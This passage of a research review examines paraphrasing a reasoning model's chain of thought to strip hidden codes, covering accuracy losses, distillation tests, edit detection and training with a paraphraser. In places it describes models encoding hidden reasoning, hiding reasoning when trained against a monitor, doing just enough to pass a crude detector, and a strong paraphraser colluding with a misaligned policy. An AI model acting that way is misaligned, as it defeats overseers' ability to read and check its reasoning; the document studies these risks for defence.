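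The two-digit problem shows what paraphrasing can lose. A model started by writing the number as 10a + b, then wrote, "But maybe there's a simpler way to think about it." The paraphraser kept the algebra but turned this doubt into a decision to use a single letter, N, "for simplicity". A mathematician would consider the two versions equivalent, but the original left open whether there was a simpler approach. A model is more likely to reconsider its approach when it continues from that question than when the choice already seems settled.

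The instructions to the paraphraser probably made this worse. It had to preserve all the information and make each step follow naturally from the last, with no logical gaps. A careful editor given those instructions would tidy up a false start followed by "hmm, let me see". A prompt that asked the paraphraser to keep expressions of uncertainty might do less harm, but von Recum and colleagues used only one prompt.

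The researchers also tried to restore some doubt by adding the word "Wait" immediately after each intervention on the logic problems. After a paraphrase, this recovered some of the lost majority robustness, an average of 3 points at the 10% cut but only 0.2 points at the 90% cut. The same word raised robustness by about 20 points after an early switch to unrelated reasoning, even though that intervention already provoked plenty of doubt. "Wait" may therefore help simply by prompting the model to think again, whatever came before. A more decisive experiment would compare two paraphrases of the same trace, one that keeps the model's doubts and one that removes them.

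Another result makes it less likely that unfamiliar wording alone explains the considerable harm done by an ordinary model's early paraphrases. In a separate test at the 30% cut, von Recum and colleagues had some models continue traces that others had started. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a majority robustness of 94.0% when it continued its own interrupted traces and 93.8% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, so the other reasoning model's text did it no noticeable harm.

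One plausible explanation is that the paraphrases resembled worked solutions in a textbook, and the models continued in that style without stopping to check their work. If so, a developer might avoid much of the loss by using a paraphraser that writes like a reasoning model. This could weaken the safeguard if the paraphraser also reproduced habits that carried hidden information, but it could limit that risk by expressing doubt in its own words and at its own length.

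### Whether paraphrasing makes traces shorter

Von Recum and colleagues report that paraphrasing shortens traces, as one would expect of a model that questions itself less. But their breakdown by cut position shows increases of 15% to 51%, because two of the nine models wrote much longer traces. Llama-Nemotron-8B's grew by 238% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's by 331%, while the other seven models' traces shrank by 22% to 62%. The median model's traces became 37% shorter, but the two large increases made traces about 28% longer on average.

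Phi's increase probably has little to do with paraphrasing, since its traces grew by at least 390% after every other intervention, including 404% after the ordinary next step. They were about 14% shorter after paraphrasing than after that step. Llama-Nemotron-8B is the real exception, since its traces grew by only 9% after the ordinary step. The evidence therefore supports a shortening effect in most of the nine models, but the figure of about 60% that the researchers give for most of them fits only three.

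At the earliest cut, reasoning was reportedly 59% to 61% shorter in four of the five models. The paraphraser had reworded only a tenth of each trace by then, so its shorter wording can explain only a small part of the reduction. Most of it must have come from the models reasoning more briefly afterward.

QwQ-32B's traces shrank by 44% and EXAONE-Deep-32B's by 22%, but neither model clearly lost accuracy. Some of their usual checking was probably unnecessary on problems this easy. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote far more than usual and still lost 19 points at the earliest cut in mathematics, so stopping too soon cannot explain its loss, though it may explain those of the R1-Distill models.

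### Whether models notice the change

A model that realised someone had rewritten its reasoning might stop to comment on the change, distrust its earlier results or redo them. Any of these would be a further drawback of paraphrasing. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* indicates that current open-weight models rarely notice. The study tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on graduate-level science, general academic questions and the 2025 AIME.

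In the test closest to paraphrasing during reasoning, the researchers took half the traces and paraphrased the first half of each, leaving the other traces unchanged. They warned the models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked them to say so if they noticed this as they continued working. The models' accuracy on paraphrases stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, sometimes below it, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In early trials without the warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes of any kind.

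The models had even more trouble finding a single paraphrased step, identifying it only a few per cent of the time even when the researchers told them it was there. They were much better at finding an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem, which they located in 43% to 90% of cases on the general academic questions. They were also about as good at spotting certain other changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. The models seem to notice text that doesn't fit the argument rather than text that departs from their own style.

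This fits the finding that paraphrasing provokes less doubt than other interventions. Paraphrasing may still affect the models, since von Recum and colleagues could detect the change in a model's internal activations, even if the model's output does not mention it. Their models were smaller and mostly older than the four in the detection study, but the two findings together make it plausible that paraphrasing changes how a model continues without making it more careful.

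*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tested all four models as released and notes that further training might improve detection. A policy trained with a paraphraser might therefore learn to detect the paraphrasing and account for its likely errors.

The detection study could not include proprietary frontier models because their developers do not let users supply the beginning of a chain of thought. Only the developers can run this kind of experiment on them, so there is little public evidence about the strongest models.

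### The difficulty of dividing reasoning into chunks

In all of these experiments, the researchers cut and reworded traces that the model had already finished. Step-wise paraphrasing has to happen while the model writes, so a program needs a signal for when to pause the model. One solution is to ask the model to enclose each thought in tags, so that the program can call the paraphraser whenever a closing tag appears.

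In an exploratory experiment at Anthropic, asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks lowered its pass@1 on the MATH competition questions by 7%, even without paraphrasing. The result is informal, and it is unclear whether the 7% is an absolute or relative drop. Either would be comparable to many of the losses that von Recum and colleagues measured after paraphrasing.

The tags therefore complicate any test of step-wise paraphrasing on a model that has not learned to use them. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems normally, 83% with the tags alone, and 80% with the tags and a paraphraser. The rewording accounts for only three points of the ten-point drop, but without the tags-only score, the whole drop could be mistaken for its effect.

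The remedy is to run the model with tags but no paraphraser and use that score as the baseline. A researcher could also first train the model on ordinary traces divided into tagged blocks, which would get it used to the tags but not to the paraphraser's style.

A program could also divide the reasoning without tags. Von Recum and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which reasoning models already use to separate steps, and a program could do the same during generation without telling the model. However, a step may be a single equation, which gives the paraphraser little to reword and no context. The program could wait for several steps, but longer chunks let the policy use its original wording for longer before the paraphrase replaces it.

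### From one rewrite to many

Von Recum and colleagues reworded each trace once and then let the model continue without further changes. The 90% cut comes close to whole-trace paraphrasing at deployment, because the model has already done most of its reasoning in its own words. The average loss of about 2 points in both mathematics and science is a reasonable first estimate for that setup, at least for problems the model can already solve.

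The damage from step-wise paraphrasing is harder to estimate, but it could be much greater than from a single rewrite. The models began expressing less doubt after just one paraphrase. Paraphrasing every chunk could remove the few doubts that remained, and the model would write each new chunk partly in imitation of earlier paraphrases. With each chunk, its reasoning could drift further from the style in which it works best.

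But the losses might not keep growing if most of the harm comes from an early change of style, because later paraphrases would only continue a style the model has already adopted. Some checks would also survive. If a model writes "wait, let me check" and performs the check within the same chunk, it has the result before the paraphraser intervenes. The risk is greater when a chunk ends with the doubt, because the paraphraser may remove it before the model acts on it. The length and placement of chunks could therefore affect accuracy as much as the quality of the paraphrases.

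A researcher could separate these possibilities by rewording the same model's reasoning once, five times and at every chunk, with unreworded chunks as a control. No published experiment appears to have done this. The experiment would also need harder problems than existing tests used, because doubt is most useful in long attempts with several abandoned approaches. Von Recum and colleagues excluded the longest 2% of their mathematics traces and every problem that any of the nine models failed.

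None of these experiments included programming. The closest task is bracket-closing, in the logic set, where one wrong symbol makes the answer wrong but no program has to run. A loss of doubt might hurt a coding model less if it can run tests and see its mistakes, but paraphrasing might hurt it more if the paraphraser alters a name or an error message that the model needs later. For mathematics, the experiments provide a range of measured losses as a starting point, although these models were not trained with a paraphraser, which might have reduced the losses.

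## Experiments that train a model on reworded reasoning

In the experiments so far, the models were first given paraphrased reasoning in the middle of a problem. Training on such text might recover some of the lost accuracy, because a model could adapt to the paraphraser's style. Researchers can test this through distillation by training one copy of a model on original traces and another on paraphrased ones, then comparing their accuracy. This setup places the paraphraser offline.

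### The test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In 2025, a researcher at Anthropic used this method to look for encoded reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researcher started with 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model had solved math problems correctly. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reworded each trace. The researcher then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, to imitate the paraphrases and the short final answers, and trained a second copy on the original traces.

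The paraphraser was instructed to use common formatting and certain standard conventions, and it sampled at temperature 1, which made its wording partly random. Both features help remove a code hidden in the original text. Suppose the original model numbered a list when an equation was about to follow and used bullets otherwise. Always using bullets, or choosing between the two at random, would remove that signal, while always swapping numbers and bullets would leave it equally useful to the student, the model that learns by imitation.

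The two students had nearly the same pass@1 on 1,500 samples from the MATH competition questions. The researcher's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. The sampling error of an accuracy a measured on n questions is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

With 1,500 questions and an assumed accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1 point for each student, or about 1.4 points for the difference between two independent scores. Chance could easily produce a gap this large. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this estimate because both students answered the same questions.

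This result indicates that the reasoning contained no code. It also shows that changed meaning, unfamiliar style and the loss of useful phrases had little combined effect in this setting, since they too would have made the second student worse.

The paraphraser may have helped by preserving the original model's expressions of doubt. In one problem, the model had to find the fourth corner of a rectangle and wrote, "Actually I think I was making this too complicated." The paraphraser changed this to "This is wrong. Let's try something different," which exaggerates the doubt but still leads to a new approach. In another problem, the model correctly found that csc 330° is −2 and decided to double-check, but the paraphraser replaced this with a statement that the result was wrong. The students learned this habit and sometimes wrote "This is wrong" after a correct step, apparently without much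 harm to their scores.

Von Recum and colleagues' paraphraser removed such doubts instead, and their models were not trained on paraphrased text. Either difference could explain why the Claude students lost so little.

### Variations and controls

In another version, the researcher split each trace into chunks before paraphrasing it and used slightly different instructions. The paraphrases were less consistent in style, and the student trained on them did slightly worse. The same pattern appeared with several base models, so the researcher thought it was probably real. This result is more relevant to step-wise paraphrasing than the main result is.

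The exact loss from chunking is uncertain. In the main comparison, the researcher discarded a trace and its paraphrase if their lengths differed by more than 25%, which removed about a tenth of the pairs, but did not apply this filter to the chunked version. The researcher says the measured scores slightly understate how far training on the chunked version fell behind training on the originals.

The researcher also trained four weaker base models. They ended up much less accurate than the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but training on paraphrased rather than original traces made little difference to their accuracy.

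Deleting words at random did more damage, though the researcher tried this on only one of the weaker models. Accuracy fell slightly when 5% of the words were missing and much more when 20% were. The drop was about the same for original and paraphrased traces. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, deletion should have lowered accuracy more for the originals. But a student model also has trouble imitating text with missing words, and this may have hidden any difference.

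Two further controls tested whether the students needed the reasoning. One student learned to leave its reasoning empty. Another learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it plenty of room for computation but no useful text. Both did badly, and the gap between reasoning and no reasoning was more than 50 points. The near-equal scores in the main test therefore cannot mean that the problems were too easy for reasoning to matter.

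### How much encoded reasoning could remain

The paraphraser surely left some features of the original text intact, and a code might have survived in them. The researcher made a rough estimate of how much such a code could contribute. Let g be the gap in accuracy between the two students and f the share of the hidden links that paraphrasing breaks. If accuracy falls in proportion to the links broken, the whole code is worth

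E = g / f

The paraphrases looked fairly standardised and varied at random in other respects, so the researcher judged that f was at least a fifth. The code would then account for at most five times the gap, or about 7 points, compared with more than 50 points for reasoning as a whole. By the same logic, the researcher would be very concerned about a gap of 5 points in a newer model, because the code could then account for as much as 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning.

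The estimate depends heavily on f, which nobody measured. The limit would be 14 points if paraphrasing broke a tenth of the links, and 28 points if it broke a twentieth. The calculation also multiplies the sampling error. If the true gap were 4 points, which is barely within the sampling error of the two scores, the limit would be 20 points even if f were a fifth.

Accuracy may not fall in proportion, either. A code that repeats its message could lose a fifth of its links without affecting the answers, in which case the gap wouldn't measure the code's value. The comparison with 50 points has another weakness. As the researcher acknowledged, a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of that benefit, so a low limit in points doesn't prove that most of the reasoning is visible.

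Another objection is that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comes from the same developer as the model whose reasoning it reworded, so it might recognise and preserve a code that the two share. The researcher thought this very unlikely but wanted to see the test repeated with other paraphrasers. A much weaker paraphraser may not be practical, since it was very hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword text of this length.

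A paraphraser can also add hidden signals. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text on unrelated subjects. When a student was trained on these paraphrases, its preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. The paraphrases were faithful, so a reader checking their content would not have noticed the signal. Training on reworded traces could therefore replace one set of hidden signals with another.

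For estimating how much performance is lost to paraphrasing, the size of the gap matters more than the limit on encoded reasoning, because a developer loses about 1.4 points whether or not encoded reasoning causes the loss.

### Why distillation is a lenient test

The students were trained on paraphrased traces, but no paraphraser reworded their own reasoning at test time. A paraphrasing error therefore affected only one of 10,000 training examples, whereas an error during a live attempt can ruin that attempt.

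Flawed training examples can lower a model's accuracy surprisingly little. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on solutions written by a larger model. When the solutions all had correct answers, the trained model solved 23% of the MATH test problems. When a quarter of them were replaced with thoroughly flawed ones, containing invented formulas and false lemmas, the score fell only to 18%.

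In the earlier example of step-wise paraphrasing, uncorrected errors in about a quarter of traces reduced accuracy from 80% to about 59%. In a training set, the same error rate would leave one error in each of about a quarter of the traces, which is much less damage than in the experiment that found a 5-point drop.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found similar tolerance in a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 4,618 correct mathematical traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and on versions of those traces damaged in various ways. The student averaged 66.3% on four mathematical benchmarks after training on intact traces, 62.0% when random digits replaced 70% of the digits in the traces, and 2.7% when they replaced all of them. A student can evidently learn how to reason from traces whose arithmetic is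 mostly wrong, as long as some of it is right. But a policy could hardly solve a problem if a paraphraser changed the digits in its working this way.

The selection of traces made the Claude test even more lenient. The original traces were all correct, so the students never had to learn from failed attempts. The length filter probably removed some of the worst paraphrases, since a text that shrinks by more than a quarter may have lost steps. A developer could apply the same filter during reinforcement learning, but would then have to paraphrase the rejected chunks again or abandon the rollouts.

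Claude had also written the traces under a relatively generous length limit, so it had little reason to compress its thoughts. The researcher argued that the result is still evidence against heavy use of a code, because English stores information inefficiently and even mild length limits should encourage something denser. It is unclear whether the result would hold for traces written under a tight limit.

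Most importantly, the policy had found all these solutions by reinforcement learning without a paraphraser. If it had used a code to find some of them, the second student would still have benefited from those solutions. The test therefore measures how well a model can learn reworded solutions, not how well a policy can find new ones while a paraphraser keeps changing its text.

### Small models trained on scrambled reasoning

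*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when training traces lose their meaning entirely. The study used artificial school mathematics problems, each with many related quantities. In one problem, the solver must find the number of organs in a salt marsh from the numbers of certain organs in each manatee and of manatees in each salt marsh. A program generates the problems along with the quantities each step should use, so it can check every line of a solution.

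The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that need up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces. Some learned from correct traces and some from traces that belonged to other problems. For others, the researchers scrambled the tokens of each trace's opening sentences into one unreadable block. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

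| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

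A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the lowest scores for the longer problems are close to worthless.

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences had no noticeable effect, although it made about 21% of the tokens unreadable. This is probably partly because a correct trace has to begin with quantities stated in the problem, which the model can reread in the question. Scrambling more of the trace makes results unreadable that appear nowhere else, and accuracy on longer problems then falls steeply. Even so, a model trained with 30% of sentences scrambled solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces.

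The 82% for swapped traces is less remarkable given that the model trained without any traces reached 88%. Most of the successes also came from short problems, which these models can solve without writing anything useful first.

The results suggest that a model can adapt to strange text if the text is strange in the same way throughout training. They are weaker evidence about faithful paraphrasing, because scrambling also destroys the meaning. These models had also learned only one kind of problem, in a rigid format. A large model starts with broad knowledge of ordinary language, which could make faithful paraphrases easier to learn and gibberish harder. It also writes long traces in which it abandons approaches and corrects itself, which these small models never learned to do. Puduppully's team caution against extending the findings directly to frontier systems.

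Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the grammar and arithmetic were correct but a step used the wrong quantities. A faithful paraphraser would preserve that error, and the answer might still be right. Equal accuracy before and after rewording is therefore good evidence that rewording does little harm to performance, but weaker evidence that the answers follow from the plain meaning of the text.

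### Code, and less harmless rewriting

The Claude test included no programming. The closest experiment on code comes from research into preventing distillation. Developers who show users a model's reasoning may not want competitors to train on it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of rewording traces, intended to keep them informative to people but make them worse training material. The method turns expressions such as "hmm" and "wait" into plain statements and moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

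Students trained on the rewritten traces did much worse than students trained on the originals. The table shows accuracy for both groups, with the original traces first. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.6 → 59.1 | 15.0 → 8.8 | 12.2 → 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.0 → 80.0 | 32.7 → 22.1 | 34.9 → 29.0 |
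| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.1 → 70.9 | 21.0 → 12.3 | 36.6 → 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 → 82.3 | 43.8 → 25.8 | 55.6 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7 → 89.7 | 54.2 → 46.9 | 71.0 → 62.4 |

The average loss was about 7 points on code, 9 on MATH-500 and 10 on the AIME, so code was not clearly more fragile than mathematics. The largest student lost only 3 points on MATH-500 but 7 on the AIME and nearly 9 on code. A developer who relies on the Claude result, which Anthropic tested on MATH alone, could therefore miss most of the damage to a strong model. Even with more training data, students trained on rewritten traces did worse than students trained on originals.

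An ordinary paraphraser would probably do less harm, because it has no reason to put conclusions first. A student that imitates that order has to state a result before working it out. Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the reordering is the main cause of the harm. Removing all words such as "wait" from their training traces lowered the average score from 66.3% to 63.0%, whereas shuffling all the reasoning steps lowered it to 56.1%, about the same as with no training on traces. Even the 3.3-point loss may be mostly noise, because removing only a fifth of those words gave a slightly lower score than removing all of them. If expressions of doubt matter this little once a student has trained without them, training could undo much of the damage that von Recum and colleagues measured.

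Instructions to the rewriter can make the damage far worse. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to search for instructions that would make another model's rewriting as harmful as possible to student models. The answers remained correct and the text coherent, but student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, and the harm was greater for stronger students. A developer would not deliberately choose such instructions, but the result shows that paraphrased traces can have correct answers and fluent text and still be bad to learn from, so each paraphraser would need its own training test.

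Shortening the reasoning also seems to hurt performance. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared training on DeepSeek-R1's traces with training on summaries and explanations of them. On a question-answering task, three of the four student models performed best when trained on the original traces. A paraphraser that summarizes a trace would therefore probably reduce performance more than one that keeps every step.

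Rewording can also improve training data. Chandra's team told a language model to paraphrase solutions written by people, keeping them correct and adding no new details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised one model's score on MATH from 30% to 37% and a smaller model's from 17% to 20%. On 200 basic Python problems, three models improved by 5, 6 and 18 points. With so few problems, chance could explain the two smaller gains but not the largest.

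Chandra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the paraphrases being closer to what the student models would write. However, paraphrasing made the text only about 3% less surprising to the base model. It may help less with traces from a reasoning model, because these are already fairly predictable to another language model. Still, if the paraphraser in the Claude test made the traces easier to imitate, that benefit could have hidden some damage from changed meaning or lost code.

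Style may matter more for programming. *TraceForge* (2026) notes that an earlier method of writing artificial reasoning for student models gave weaker results on programming tasks, which were associated with mismatches in style and format. Its own method keeps a strong model's answer but writes the reasoning in the style of the student's model family. A developer could similarly use a paraphraser from the same family as the policy, though it might preserve a hidden code in the reasoning.

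As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Claude test on programming traces or on a frontier model released in 2026. The researcher has suggested an experiment that would bring distillation closer to step-wise paraphrasing. A student would train on traces in which the first few chunks are paraphrased and marked as such, with the number varying at random. It would then solve new problems while a paraphraser reworded each chunk as it appeared. The student would already be used to the markers and the style, so the lower accuracy that Anthropic saw from tags alone should not confuse the result. Any remaining loss would better reflect how much a live paraphraser lowers the accuracy of a model that has learned to work with one.

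## Reinforcement learning with the paraphraser in the loop

In the distillation experiments, the student reasoned without a paraphraser. Reinforcement learning with step-wise paraphrasing rewrites the policy's reasoning step by step in every rollout and rewards the policy when it still succeeds. No published run has measured how this affects accuracy, so the best available evidence is how the training works and the results of experiments with looser constraints.

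### One training step

In each rollout of Sarah's shopping problem, the policy writes a chunk, the frozen paraphraser rewords it, and the policy continues from the new version until it gives an answer. A checker scores the answer 1 or 0.

Training then makes the policy's own text more or less probable, depending on the reward. It skips the paraphraser's sentences because the policy didn't generate them. Developers treat the output of a calculator or search engine the same way.

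Let cₖ be the kth chunk as the policy wrote it and c′ₖ the reworded version. If π is the policy and φ the paraphraser, the probability of a complete rollout with n chunks and answer y to question x is

Πₖ [ π(cₖ | x, c′₁ … c′ₖ₋₁) · φ(c′ₖ | cₖ) ] · π(y | x, c′₁ … c′ₙ)

The objective J is the average reward r over such rollouts. To increase it, training follows the gradient

∇J = E[ r · ( Σₖ ∇ log π(cₖ | x, c′₁ … c′ₖ₋₁) + ∇ log π(y | x, c′₁ … c′ₙ) ) ]

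The paraphraser influences which rollouts occur, but φ does not appear in the gradient because training never changes the paraphraser's weights. The paraphraser acts as a random part of the environment. The formula also shows that the trainer has to score each original chunk as a continuation of the reworded chunks before it. If it scored the chunk as a continuation of the original text, it would update the policy for a context that never occurred in the rollout.

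*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, describes a common way to do this in practice. The policy makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt receives a score relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. The score applies to the whole attempt, so good and bad steps within it get equal credit.

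### Why the paraphraser makes learning noisier

Suppose the policy writes "The pens add $4" and the paraphraser changes this to "The pens are $4 each". The policy then adds $8 for two pens, answers 20 and gets no reward. Training makes everything the policy wrote in that rollout less likely, including the correct line about the notebooks and the clear line about the pens. In the next rollout, the paraphraser might preserve the meaning of the same two lines, and the policy would get the full reward.

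Scoring attempts relative to the group can magnify the paraphraser's mistakes. If all 16 attempts at an easy question succeed, they get the same reward and the question has no effect on the policy. If the paraphraser makes one attempt fail, that attempt scores −3.9 and the other 15 score about +0.26 each, so the question affects the policy only because of the paraphraser's mistake.

Mistakes that strike at random average out over enough rollouts, but the averaging takes longer when there are more of them. Suppose that a policy succeeds 80% of the time when it checks its arithmetic and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₀. The number of rollouts needed to measure the benefit of checking, to a given relative precision, is proportional to

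[ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

As calculated earlier, paraphrasing leaves 74% of traces intact when the uncorrected error rate is 0.5% per chunk and each trace has 60 chunks. If every damaged trace fails, the success rates then fall to 59% and 30%, and the policy needs about twice as many rollouts. With an error rate of 0.05% over 60 chunks, 97% of traces survive and the policy needs only 9% more rollouts. With an error rate of 0.5% over 200 chunks, 37% survive and it needs six times as many. Long traces could therefore make learning much slower even when each paraphrase is good.

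Even without a paraphraser, rewards based only on answers assign credit badly. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses models that learn to predict what a program will return. A trace can get the program's variables wrong, arrive at the right value by luck, and earn the same reward as a trace that was right at every line. A paraphrasing error causes the opposite problem by making good reasoning go unrewarded.

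A developer could reduce the noise by sampling several paraphrases and averaging the results. With whole-trace paraphrasing, this takes little extra compute because each additional paraphrase needs only one more short answer. With step-wise paraphrasing, each version of a chunk needs its own continuation, and the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable. The developer could instead make the paraphraser deterministic, so that it always rewords a given chunk the same way. But random variation helps break up hidden codes, and a policy could more easily learn to exploit fixed substitutions.

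### Whether the policy can adapt

The losses measured on finished models came from text they had never learned to work with. A policy trained with the paraphraser continues from reworded text in every rollout, so such text soon becomes familiar. The policy also gets feedback on which writing habits still work after paraphrasing. Ambiguous sentences fail more often than clear ones, and this difference persists over many rollouts. The policy might learn to state important results twice, for example, or to finish a check before the chunk ends.

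Kokotajlo has suggested that a bit of fine-tuning might remove the accuracy penalty. He proposed training Claude to solve problems while a paraphraser constantly intervenes in its rollouts.

Schulz makes a related argument about a different safeguard, which he calls trusted KV caching. As the policy writes, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text, and the policy has to use the copy's internal representations of earlier tokens instead of its own. This changes nothing at first because the two models start out identical, and the policy then learns under the conditions in which it will be used. A policy trained with a paraphraser also learns under those conditions, but the paraphraser disturbs it from the first rollout.

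Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) write in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that paraphrasing can moderately hurt models that haven't been trained to handle it, but that current models seem robust to some forms of paraphrasing when training supplements it. For the second claim, they cite Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Mythos, which reports repeating the distillation test and again finding that students performed similarly with original and paraphrased traces. No paraphraser was running while those students solved problems, so the result supports Kokotajlo's suggestion only indirectly.

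The Anthropic researcher who ran the original distillation test had three worries about paraphrasing live reasoning. One was that the reasoning would be hard to divide into suitable chunks. Reinforcement learning could probably teach the format, since DeepSeek used a reward to get its model to put its reasoning inside tags. But if the policy places its own breaks, training would favor chunks that are as long as possible, because fewer rewordings mean fewer errors, so the developer would have to cap their length.

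Another worry was that a trace beginning with a large block of paraphrased text would be unfamiliar to the model. Training should help most with this problem. A developer could even start before reinforcement learning, by training the model on the partly paraphrased traces that the researcher suggested for distillation. DeepSeek did something comparable when it first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

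The researcher's remaining worry was that the reasoning could degrade for reasons unrelated to hidden codes, as the policy repeatedly imitates the paraphrases and the paraphraser rewords the imitations. Training can address the policy's part in this by teaching it to keep its own chunks distinct and precise, but it can't change what a frozen paraphraser does to them.

The loss of doubt that von Recum and colleagues observed could be a harder problem, because reward can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during the training of R1-Zero, a version that learned from rewards without first imitating examples of reasoning. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. The policy evidently learns to question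 its work when this raises its reward, but it may never do so if a paraphraser deletes its first expressions of doubt before it can act on them. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of rollouts has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16, while one that occurs in 1% has a 15% chance.

A policy may also adapt in ways that make the safeguard ineffective. In a similar case, models in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) seem to have learned to include just enough words of a required language to pass a crude detector.

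### A penalty that does useful work

Schulz argues that some of the accuracy loss helps make the safeguard work, because the loss is greatest on text that the paraphraser can't follow, and this pushes the policy back towards language the paraphraser can follow.

For each way z of reasoning about a problem, let s(z) be the chance that it reaches the right answer without paraphrasing, and q(z) the chance that paraphrasing leaves it intact. Ordinary training favours the z with the largest s(z). If damaged reasoning always fails, training with a paraphraser favours the z with the largest s(z) · q(z).

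Suppose a policy that reasons in private shorthand gets 85% of answers right without paraphrasing, but the shorthand survives rewording only 60% of the time, so its accuracy with a paraphraser is 51%. With plain English, it gets 80% right and the reasoning survives 95% of the time, for an accuracy of 76%. The policy would drift into shorthand if trained without a paraphraser. Training with one would keep it in plain English, and its accuracy would be 76% instead of 85%. Five of the nine points are lost by giving up shorthand and four to paraphrasing errors. More training or a better paraphraser could recover some of the four, but recovering the five would mean allowing the shorthand and giving up readable reasoning.

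DeepSeek and others try to make reasoning readable by adding a term to the reward, which means someone or something has to judge the text. A paraphraser rewords the reasoning without grading it, so the policy benefits only if its reasoning still works after rewording, however clear or innocent the original looks. This matters because, as Schulz notes, training a model directly against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning.

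### When the policy outgrows its paraphraser

The same formula implies that a frozen paraphraser could limit a policy to reasoning that the paraphraser can preserve, however long training continues. Suppose that, later in training, the policy could learn a method that succeeds 95% of the time, but the paraphraser preserves it only half the time. The method would then succeed about 48% of the time, so the policy would do better to keep its old method and stay at 76%. A policy trained without a paraphraser would move on to 95%, and the gap between the two policies would grow from 9 points to 19. Schulz raises the same concern about rewarding legible reasoning directly, which he thinks could cap a model's capabilities.

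*DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason to take this seriously. DeepSeek didn't show R1-Zero any human examples of reasoning because it hypothesized that human patterns might keep a model from finding better, less human ones. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces were hard to read. But the report doesn't establish that the unreadable features caused the improvement.

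The limit may be some way off, because rewording an argument is easier than inventing it. A good copy editor can improve a mathematics paper without being able to prove the theorem. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model's reasoning for attempts to cheat on programming tasks. But paraphrasing is harder than monitoring, because a paraphraser has to get every detail right and not just recognise the kind of thing the model is doing.

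Switching to a stronger paraphraser carries risks. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a weak model may miss important things, but a strong one, such as a copy of the policy, might itself be misaligned and collude with the policy. Replacing the paraphraser during training would also force the policy to adapt again. And if the new paraphraser can follow arguments that people can't, the policy will be free to use them, so accuracy may improve while the chain of thought loses the readability that the developer wanted from paraphrasing.

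### What other constraints have cost

Developers have trained models under several milder constraints on their reasoning. The best-known is the language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, so DeepSeek gave R1 extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek tested the extra reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with it they stayed consistent. The reward left accuracy comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek accepted this and used the reward for R1 because people prefer traces they can read.

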